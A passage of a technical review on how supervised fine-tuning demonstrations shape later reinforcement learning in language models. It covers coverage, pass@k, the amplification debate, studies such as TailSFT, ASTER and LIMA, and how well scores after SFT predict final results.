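Coverage is the degree to which a policy gives good answers enough probability to turn up under repeated sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this idea precise for pretraining, and Malladi and colleagues restated the definition for SFT. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that produced the demonstrations and $\hat\pi$ the model trained on them. For a number $N\ge 1$, the coverage profile is

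$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

This is the share of the demonstrators' answers that the model is at most $1/N$ times as likely to produce as the demonstrators are. A smaller share means better coverage.

The profile determines how well repeated sampling can work. If $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most one half, then $2N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough for the best of them to score, on average, within $\mathrm{Cov}_N+\varepsilon$ of the demonstrators. For $N=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 148 samples. Chen and colleagues also proved a converse, that poor coverage makes repeated sampling fail in the worst case.

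Nobody can compute the profile for human demonstrators, because nobody knows how likely they are to write a given answer. Researchers instead measure pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct. Its expected value is the average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over all problems, where $p$ is the probability that a sampled answer to a problem is correct. If $K$ is close to the number of rollouts per problem in training, pass@K also estimates how often reinforcement learning will start with at least one correct answer to learn from.

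The guarantee is relative to the demonstrators, so their quality matters too. Chen and colleagues consider demonstrators who are right 10 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling can still find correct answers, but the number of samples needed and the bound on the error both grow tenfold. If no demonstrator ever solves the problem, covering their answers well does not help.

A model with lower cross-entropy, the loss that SFT minimises, can still have worse coverage. Lowering cross-entropy also lowers the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$ over the demonstrators' answers. The coverage profile is how often this logarithm reaches $\log N$. The average can fall even as more answers, or more important ones, reach that threshold.

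Suppose that 90 per cent of prompts are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and that each prompt has one right answer, which the demonstrators always give. Two models trained on their answers might compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, easy prompts | 95% | 50% |
| Probability of the right answer, hard prompts | 0.2% | 10% |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.85 |
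| pass@1 | 85.5% | 46.0% |
| Coverage profile at N = 16 (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
| pass@16 | 90.3% | 98.1% |

Model A has a lower loss than Model B and is far more accurate on a single attempt, but it has only a 3 per cent chance of solving a hard problem within 16 attempts, compared with 81 per cent for Model B. Reinforcement learning on hard prompts would therefore have many more correct answers to reinforce if it started from Model B.

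Cross-entropy can also make a model look worse than it is. If one demonstrator in a thousand gives a certain answer, a set of 500 demonstrations has a 61 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that copies the observed frequencies of such a set gives that answer zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the model has missed only a thousandth of what demonstrators write. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why coverage can be good even when the loss is very high.

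They also trained models to find paths through graphs. KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage could get worse, and for large $N$ coverage better predicted success under repeated sampling. However, their main theorem shows that fitting demonstrations with the log loss improves coverage as the data grow, often faster than it improves cross-entropy. The mismatch is therefore a reason to choose checkpoints and SFT methods carefully rather than to avoid SFT. The next section discusses a variant that Malladi and colleagues use for this purpose.

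### Where the reward model is reliable

When a learned model provides the reward, few groups of rollouts lack a training signal, because even poor answers get different scores. The policy can then improve in small steps if the reward model ranks its new answers correctly. The accuracy of this ranking depends partly on SFT. For example, InstructGPT's reward model was trained mostly on answers from SFT models, so it had to extrapolate when it scored very different answers.

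If the reward model overrates an answer by $e$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies that answer's probability by an extra $\exp(e/\beta)$ before rescaling. With $\beta=0.2$, an error of 1 raises the answer's odds against a correctly scored one 148-fold. A real advantage of 1 would have the same effect, and training cannot distinguish the two. A KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy's answers similar to those that people compared. A program that checks answers correctly does not make such errors, which helps explain why developers of reasoning models are more willing to drop the penalty.

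The demonstrations also affect which answers labellers can compare. If the SFT model never expresses uncertainty, labellers never see an answer that does, and the reward model gets no direct evidence of how they would rate one. If the model's answers to a prompt are nearly identical, ranking them provides little information. And if the answers are all weak, the reward model learns to distinguish bad answers from mediocre ones, although later in training it will need to recognise which of several good answers is best.

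Developers can reduce this dependence by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. A minority of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning. Using an existing reward model, as Amazon did, creates a different mismatch because that model was trained on other models' answers. Neither company tested how changing only the SFT model affects the reward model's accuracy, so their work does not show how large that effect is.

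### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate fundamental and unresolved.

Some of the best-controlled evidence for amplification comes from *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew all the text the models had seen. It included up to three sets of worked solutions to maths problems, each written by a different model in a recognisable format. Two sets used program code and the third used ordinary language. The team then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tracked which format the models used.

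Within the first pass through the problems, the models usually settled on one format and almost stopped using the others. Accuracy rose most during this shift. The format they settled on was not always the most common one at the start. In one run, it initially made up 28 per cent of the answers, while another format made up 62 per cent. When the team doubled the amount of that other format in pretraining, the model settled on it instead, even though its solutions were less accurate, and the final results were worse. Small differences in earlier training data can therefore determine what reinforcement learning amplifies.

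Under the optimal-policy formula, one format should not have taken over so completely. Correct solutions in different formats earned the same reward, so their relative odds should have stayed the same. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, whereas with the lower coefficient pass@64 declined slightly by the end of training.

Yue and colleagues looked for the same narrowing in larger models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1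 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of the base model's success, although a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a number correctly. The team checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning behind it. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass all its tests. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

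Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers varied as much as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large $K$. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which does not fit easily with the *Echo Chamber* result.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with easier problems. Reinforcement learning corrected 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model had got wrong under greedy decoding. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 random samples. Nearly a quarter of its individual samples were already correct, so these problems did not test the limits of its ability. The paper also reports that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

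ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, makes the best-known case for the other side, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Training length is a plausible reason for the disagreement. If success on one problem raises the odds of success on another, a longer run can reach solutions that the initial model could not. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained in a much larger run would overtake the base model.

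*KARL* (2026) reports expansion in a search agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent scored as well in one attempt as the base model did with the best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of 16. Amplification could also produce a gain this large. If training raises an agent's success rate on a task from 2 to 20 per cent, its chance of solving the task within two attempts is 36 per cent, compared with 28 per cent within 16 attempts before training. Distinguishing the two explanations would take far more samples from the base model.

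Whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do depends partly on how expansion is defined. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only problems that the trained agent can solve and the base agent could not solve with any number of attempts. Almost no problem could meet that definition if it were taken literally, because a language model sampled without restrictions gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a right answer. A practical test has to measure whether training brings a solution within reach of a realistic amount of computation.

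Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can achieve depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more likely. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately, then used reinforcement learning to learn to compute $f(g(x))$, which they had not seen before. If the skills themselves are missing, the model probably needs more demonstrations or other training data first.

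### Is SFT quality a ceiling?

OpenAI's summarisation study shows that a model trained with reinforcement learning can write better answers than its demonstrators. Reinforcement learning can make the SFT model's better answers typical, and so raise its average above that of the people it copied. The quality of the SFT model is often described as a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but it does not limit the final model to its demonstrators' level.

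A more careful version of this claim treats the initial model's success rate over many attempts as the upper limit, as Yue and colleagues do with pass@256. But all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below that limit. On the problems behind this gap, the algorithms failed to make reliable use of solutions the initial model could already find, and better coverage alone would not have fixed this.

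SFT can also raise the limit. The same team compared a Qwen maths model with a version fine-tuned on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested, so demonstrations from a stronger model had widened the range of problems that sampling could solve.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT narrows what reinforcement learning can explore. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and trained each copy on maths problems in several ways. Some runs applied reinforcement learning directly, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, and others applied SFT first.

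On GSM8K, reinforcement learning without prior SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. For a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs at that stage did not improve. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The team concluded that SFT, not reinforcement learning, constrains exploration.

Direct reinforcement learning may have produced only the gains that SFT provided when it came first. SFT raised pass@32 considerably before reinforcement learning began, and from 10 billion pretraining tokens onward the two routes ended with similar pass@32. The measurements also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model often needed more attempts than that to overtake the model trained with reinforcement learning.

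The results depended on the variety of the demonstrations as well as the order of the stages. The standard SFT set had one solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues trained on all the solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1. Training on several correct solutions to the same problem seems to teach a model ways to reach the answer that it would not find by sampling.

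Direct reinforcement learning, which starts without demonstrations, did worse relative to SFT on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on the easier GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter model started at a higher level than the small model but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining produced much larger gains and brought direct reinforcement learning level with SFT. Across these experiments, models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

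The limit is therefore less fixed than the word "ceiling" suggests. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses the word, but argues that finding new solutions takes exponentially more search when the base model's pass@k is poor. More computation can cover some of that search, and process rewards or better demonstrations can reduce how much is needed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended writing, pass@k depends on who judges the answers, and the studies of reasoning provide little evidence of how far RLHF can go there.

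In Qu's experiments on synthetic tasks, small language models that could carry out every individual step sometimes failed to improve under reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on demonstrations of how to combine the steps, the models sometimes sampled complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The demonstrations only had to make the models succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have solutions to reward.

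## Experiments that change the demonstrations and measure the result after reinforcement learning

Researchers can directly test which demonstrations best prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning copies of the model on different demonstrations, putting every copy through the same reinforcement learning, and comparing the final scores. This is expensive, so developers usually choose SFT data by the scores that models reach right after SFT. This method works only if the model that scores highest after SFT also scores highest after reinforcement learning.

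### How well SFT scores predict final scores

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut on hundreds of maths models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. The demonstrations were solutions by stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and a program checked the answers. Each score is the average pass@1 on seven benchmarks.

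For Llama 3 8B trained on one family of demonstrations, SFT scores accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in final scores in a linear fit ($R^2 = 0.43$, a correlation of about 0.66). Models with higher SFT scores therefore generally had higher final scores, but the gains from two ways of raising the SFT score did not carry over to the final score.

When Kang and colleagues trained Mistral NeMo 12B for longer on the same solutions, its SFT score kept rising up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. A model given eight epochs finished visibly worse than one given two. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to lower scores after reinforcement learning. Short solutions are close to what the model would write anyway, which Kang and colleagues think makes them easy to learn but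 poor preparation for harder reasoning.

The paper is less clear about moderate repetition. The 2025 abstract and that of the conference version, Kang et al. (2026), both report that, for the same amount of training, two passes through half the demonstrations did better than one pass through all of them in most experiments, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Yet an appendix to the 2025 version describes Llama models that scored 5 points lower with unrepeated data than with repeated data after SFT, but 5.94 points higher after reinforcement learning. The appendix used only one benchmark, MATH-500, and some of its repeated runs may have had a higher learning rate, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

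Two other measurements predicted final scores better. The first is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually rises as a model trains repeatedly on the same data. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw the same rise with InstructGPT but continued training to 16 epochs because people's ratings improved. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this could have made the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning, although their rewards came from checking answers and OpenAI's came from a reward model.

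The second is pass@64, which the team estimated from 256 samples per problem. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate of pass@$k$ is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem with 4 correct samples out of 256 contributes 0.016 to pass@1 and 0.69 to pass@64. Pass@64 therefore gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, where reinforcement learning can improve results most.

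The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and the final score. A value of 1 would mean the measurement ranked the models in the same order as their final scores.

| What the team varied | Model | SFT pass@1 | Held-out loss | SFT pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
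| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The table has gaps because held-out loss is not comparable between models trained on different kinds of solution, as some held-out sets are harder to predict. Although the project trained hundreds of models, each of these comparisons seems to rest on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. The team also left out its third model, Qwen3 4B, because that model's final scores hardly varied with the demonstrations. It ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe but reported the best result, which favours recipes whose results vary more.

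There is also evidence for the shortcut. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026) cites a 2025 project in which a stronger SFT model consistently ended up better after large-scale reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral NeMo more distinct examples, its SFT score and its final score both rose. A higher SFT score seems to predict a better final score when it comes from new examples, but much less so when it comes from training again on old or easy ones.

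### What too many epochs do to a model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models that had trained too long in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a research model whose pretraining data contained no test problems, on maths demonstrations for either 2 or 32 epochs. They then ran GRPO and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks, five of them in maths.

| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs | 32 epochs, then repaired |
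|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after SFT | 0.184 | 0.024 | – |
| Average score after SFT | 9.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Average score after reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 |

Sixteen times as much training raised the model's score by less than one point after SFT but lowered it by about two points after reinforcement learning. The model's entropy had fallen close to zero, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on one token at almost every step. On MATH-500, it scored slightly higher than the 2-epoch model in a single attempt (15.8 against 15.2 per cent) but lower over several attempts (27.0 against 30.5 per cent), as we would expect from coverage arguments.

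Low coverage may be only part of the problem. During reinforcement learning, the over-trained model produced much larger gradients than the other model, yet its weights changed less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning the model has become hard to reshape. They found that 32 epochs of training had pushed a small share of the weights very far from their original values, and that reinforcement learning made changes too small to bring them back.

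The repair first averages the over-trained weights equally with those of the base model. It then finds the neurons that contribute most to the over-confident predictions and resets them to their base-model values. The repaired model had the lowest score of the three before reinforcement learning and the highest after it. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so most of the recovery came from undoing half of the weight change from SFT. The published scores have no error bars, so the repaired model's half-point lead over the 2-epoch model could be noise.

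The result was less consistent on customer-service tasks, where Qwen3 8B had to use tools while talking to a simulated customer. After reinforcement learning, the over-trained version scored 70.3 per cent on retail tasks, against 78.3 for the moderately trained one. It scored higher on airline tasks, 19.9 against 16.1, although the paper's discussion describes a loss on both sets of tasks.

Few developers would now train for 32 epochs on millions of model-written answers, and NVIDIA's recipe peaked after about one and a half epochs. Developers are most tempted to repeat data when the set is small, and sets of expert demonstrations are usually small because they are expensive.

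### Training less on what the model already does well

Instead of stopping SFT early for every demonstration, a developer can stop it for those that the model has already learned. This is the idea of TailSFT, by Malladi and colleagues. The algorithm is short:

1. Before training, record the model's loss per token on each demonstration, $\ell_i^0$.
2. At step $t$, draw a batch and compute the current losses, $\ell_i^t$.
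3. Leave out the fraction $\gamma_t$ of the batch with the smallest $\ell_i^t-\ell_i^0$, that is, the demonstrations whose loss has fallen the most.
4. Update the model on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.

TailSFT leaves out the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most since the start of training. If the loss on one demonstration has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 and on another from 0.6 to 0.4, TailSFT leaves out the first, whereas a filter based only on current loss would leave out the second. It compares with the starting loss because the base model often has useful information about which correct answers are common and which are rare, and raising every answer to the same probability would erase that information.

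The team proved a version of this for an idealised case, in which the best policy is the base model with all wrong answers removed. In that case, some cut-off based on progress always gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any cut-off based on current loss, but a developer still has to find that cut-off.

Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on one maths dataset and three programming datasets and tested each resulting model on several benchmarks. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, with mixed effects on pass@1. The largest gain in pass@16 was from 24.2 to 41.0 per cent, on a test of predicting a program's output, and the largest loss was 2.7 points, on a programming benchmark.

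They ran GRPO on five of these combinations, with four rollouts per prompt. In the table, the first number in each pair is for ordinary SFT and the second is for TailSFT. MBPP+ is a set of short Python tasks.

| SFT data and test | pass@1 after SFT | pass@16 after SFT | pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
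| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

In all three programming rows, the TailSFT model scored lower than the ordinary SFT model on a single attempt before reinforcement learning and higher afterwards. The gains were modest, between 1.2 and 3.9 points, but required no new demonstrations and almost no extra compute. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much. With ordinary SFT, OpenCodeInstruct finished 5.1 points above BigCode. The three programming datasets ranked in the same order before and after reinforcement learning, so SFT scores would have identified the best dataset here, though not the better training method.

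TailSFT had already raised pass@16 in all five combinations. The team did not run reinforcement learning on the few cases where TailSFT had lowered it, which would have been a stricter test of the claim that coverage decides the outcome. The team also proposes a way to predict where TailSFT will help. The prediction uses problems that the base model solves some of the time, and compares how much coverage ordinary SFT loses on some of them with how much it gains on others. In the 11 combinations where the estimated losses were larger, TailSFT improved coverage in ten and left it practically unchanged in one.

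Meta applied a cruder version of the same idea to Llama 4 in 2025. It had Llama models judge the difficulty of its SFT data, discarded more than half as too easy and fine-tuned lightly on the rest. For Behemoth, the largest model, it discarded 95 per cent. Meta said that too much SFT or DPO can constrain a model and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the results on short and repeated examples, but Meta published no comparison with a model trained on the full data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

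### Several routes to the same answer

Two correct solutions can teach a model different things if they reach the answer in different ways. Bansal and colleagues found that training on about 23 solutions per problem prepared a model for reinforcement learning better than training on one, but the models given more solutions also saw many more demonstrations. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed only how much the solutions differed.

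They describe each solution by its route, or sequence of reasoning steps. A program labels the steps by fixed rules and turns their frequency, position and order into a vector. To build a diverse set of solutions, it groups similar vectors into clusters and, within each cluster, repeatedly adds the solution farthest from those already chosen. To build a set of similar solutions of the same size, it takes them from one region where the vectors are densely packed.

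The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B and RLVE, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. SFT covered 63 kinds of puzzle and reinforcement learning covered 384. On the 321 kinds absent from SFT, the model trained on diverse routes solved 16.9 percentage points more puzzles within eight attempts, although both models had practised those kinds during reinforcement learning. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other solved. Based on the overlap between the two, we calculate that it solved roughly 2,300 puzzles in total and the other model roughly 1,220. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in training. These figures come from one training run per model.

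The comparison set was deliberately narrow, and no developer would want such a set, so these gaps overstate what the method adds in practice. Random selection is a fairer baseline. On three public collections of reasoning demonstrations, Zhang, Wu and Li's method beat random selection and several more elaborate methods after reinforcement learning, with relative gains of 1.2 to 10.8 per cent in average score. On the same collections, its lead in maths over deliberately similar sets was 4.9 to 18.5 points. The selection takes little computation, about three hours on ordinary processors for 2.1 million solutions.

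Taking solutions from more models is another way to get variety. Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on puzzle solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning on maths, scored 34.1 per cent on MATH-500 when one model had written all the solutions and 65.1 per cent when twelve models had written the same number. In a related test on new puzzles, going from one teacher to twelve raised pass@64 by about 18 points, while going from 16 kinds of puzzle to 399 raised it by at most 6.4. But a group of twelve may include better teachers than the single one, and the team's control suggests that this matters. When one model wrote every candidate solution and only the selection differed, choosing diverse routes raised pass@8 by 3.4 to 6.2 points on ten maths benchmarks.

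Varied routes may help by giving GRPO more of the groups it can learn from, those with both successes and failures. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

Reinforcement learning here depends on problems that a model solves on some attempts and not others. A model with 50 per cent accuracy learns nothing if it always solves half its problems and never solves the rest, but if it solves every problem half the time, eight rollouts per problem give mixed results on 99 per cent of problems. Zhang, Wu and Li looked for this difference in a separate pair of OLMo 3 models before reinforcement learning. The diverse-route model had mixed results on 35 of 64 prompts (54.7 per cent) and the similar-route model on 30 (46.9 per cent), although the similar-route model was slightly more accurate. The explanation is plausible, but a difference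 of five prompts is weak direct evidence for it.

### Demonstrations that teach a way of working

Demonstrations can also set habits that reinforcement learning then builds on. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, studied this with models that write and run code while solving maths problems. They wanted to prevent what they call interaction collapse, in which a model stops making real use of its tools and instead does all its reasoning in text, running only a trivial piece of code at the end to check the result.

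The team used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to write 45,000 solutions that reached the correct answer with no failed tool call. They then made subsets according to how often each solution used its tools, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the full set and on each subset, and ran the same reinforcement learning stage every time. The smallest subset, about 4,000 solutions with at least nine tool calls each, gave the best final accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition. The full 45,000 ranked second, followed by the 37,000 solutions with at most five calls and then the 22,000 with at most one.

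The small subset also kept the model's entropy higher throughout reinforcement learning, which the team takes as a sign of wider exploration. The experiment rules out the number of demonstrations as the reason for the small subset's better result. It does not isolate tool use as the cause, because solutions with many tool calls are probably also longer and may come from harder problems.

The full recipe shows how little the score after SFT can say about the outcome. These are average accuracies over 16 attempts.

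| Test | Original model, text only | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 62.5% | 82.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.7% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 43.3% | 73.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 43.6% | 27.4% | 53.9% |

SFT lowered the model's scores on all four competitions, by as much as 18 points, but reinforcement learning then raised them well above the original model's. Someone who judged the demonstrations by the scores after SFT alone (the middle column) would have discarded them. Part of the final gain must come from the tools, which the original model did not have in this comparison.

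### Leaving out the demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, going straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. R1-Zero became very good at maths and programming, so demonstrations are not strictly necessary for reasoning. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, and it was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek added demonstrations in R1 largely to fix these faults. In DeepSeek's intermediate results, the first round of SFT improved instruction following but lowered AIME scores below those of R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss.

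Comparing R1-Zero with R1 does not isolate the effect of skipping SFT, because R1 also went through a second round of both SFT and reinforcement learning. Developing R1 still required training R1-Zero, which generated some of R1's first demonstrations.

Experiments on smaller models allow closer comparisons, but their results differ. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 4B, most SFT sets raised the model's score straight after SFT but led to a lower score after reinforcement learning. The two sets that helped were the longest solutions and a mixture of 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest. The mixture gave the best final result for that model. Zhang, He and colleagues found that two published sets of tool-use demonstrations, in which most solutions made only one or two tool calls, did no better than reinforcement learning alone, while their own set did much better. However,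 their "no demonstrations" condition started from a model that its makers had already trained to reason, so it shows the effect of leaving out one more round of SFT.

Chen et al. (2026), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, report a more general failure with models that reason about images. They combined SFT on long chains of reasoning with reinforcement learning in five ways: in sequence, in alternation, with a gradual transition from one to the other, by mixing the data, and by merging the trained models. The benefits of the two methods did not add up in any of these combinations, and each combination traded accuracy against reasoning style or answer length.

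The case for SFT is strongest when the model lacks something it would rarely produce by chance, such as a readable format or a long sequence of tool calls. Qwen3 models already reason well in text, and ordinary worked solutions seem to add little that they could not learn through reinforcement learning. The same demonstrations may help a weaker base model much more. For instance, Mistral NeMo's performance after reinforcement learning kept improving as Kang and colleagues trained it on more demonstrations beforehand.

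### When the reward comes from preferences

All these controlled experiments used rewards that a program can check. RLHF differs in ways that could make the initial policy matter more or less. With a learned reward model, few groups of rollouts lack a signal, so the argument about mixed successes and failures applies much less. Low entropy could still do harm, because when all the answers in a group are nearly identical, the differences between their scores are mostly reward model errors. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these errors produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

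Kang and colleagues and the ASTER team also trained without a KL penalty. RLHF usually includes this penalty, so an over-confident SFT model would be a bad reference for the penalty as well as a bad starting point for training.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., NeurIPS 2024) tested a setup closer to RLHF. Many open models at the time were trained first on demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage brought large gains, which developers credited to learning from feedback. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the demonstrations as well, SFT alone beat the existing two-stage pipelines, and adding feedback helped little. They concluded that the earlier gains had come almost entirely from using a stronger model to judge the answers than to write the demonstrations.

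This result bears on how much of RLHF's gain could have come from better demonstrations alone, which OpenAI's summarisation study left open. For AI feedback with a weak teacher, better demonstrations alone achieved nearly all of the gain, though the effect varied with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation. The feedback stage used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploration.

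The same may not hold for people. In InstructGPT, the same contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, so a stronger judge cannot explain why RLHF improved on SFT. One possible reason is that a person can recognise a good answer more easily than write one. If so, better-written demonstrations should narrow the gap between SFT and RLHF without closing it. OpenAI did not test this, since it had only one set of demonstrations.

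A proper test for RLHF would be harder to design than the maths experiments, because the demonstrations also affect the reward model. Researchers could change the demonstrations and keep the old reward model, which isolates the effect on the starting policy, but that model may score the new policy's answers inaccurately. Or they could collect new comparisons for every set of demonstrations, which is closer to practice but costs far more and mixes the effects on the policy and the reward model. People would also need to judge the final answers, because the reward model's scores are biased for a policy trained on them. In maths, the same answer key can be used for training and for the final test.

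## How many demonstrations are needed, and what makes them good

Most research on the number and quality of demonstrations tests models right after SFT. The results below do too, so some of the rankings could change after reinforcement learning.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

By 2023 some teams were fine-tuning on datasets with millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only the 1,000 demonstrations below, without reinforcement learning.

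| Source | Number | Who wrote the answers | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | 400 | Forum users | Top-rated questions, best answer with a score of at least 10 |
| wikiHow | 200 | wikiHow contributors | Articles sampled across 19 categories |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | Reddit users | By hand, from the most upvoted |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | The dataset's contributors | One random example from each of 50 tasks |
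| The LIMA researchers | 200 | The same researchers | They wrote both prompts and answers |

The researchers wanted varied prompts but answers in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, they automatically discarded answers that were very short or long, used the first person, or mentioned other answers. They wrote only a fifth of the demonstrations themselves, and for most of the rest, forum voters and wikiHow's moderators had already done much of the quality control.

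Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other models' on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 per cent of its comparisons. LIMA beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The test may have slightly favoured LIMA, because members of the research team wrote 230 of the test prompts and had been in contact with the colleagues who wrote the training prompts.

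The team then ran three smaller experiments to find out which properties of the data mattered. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on sets of at least 2,000 examples, because 1,000 gave less stable results. ChatGPT then graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

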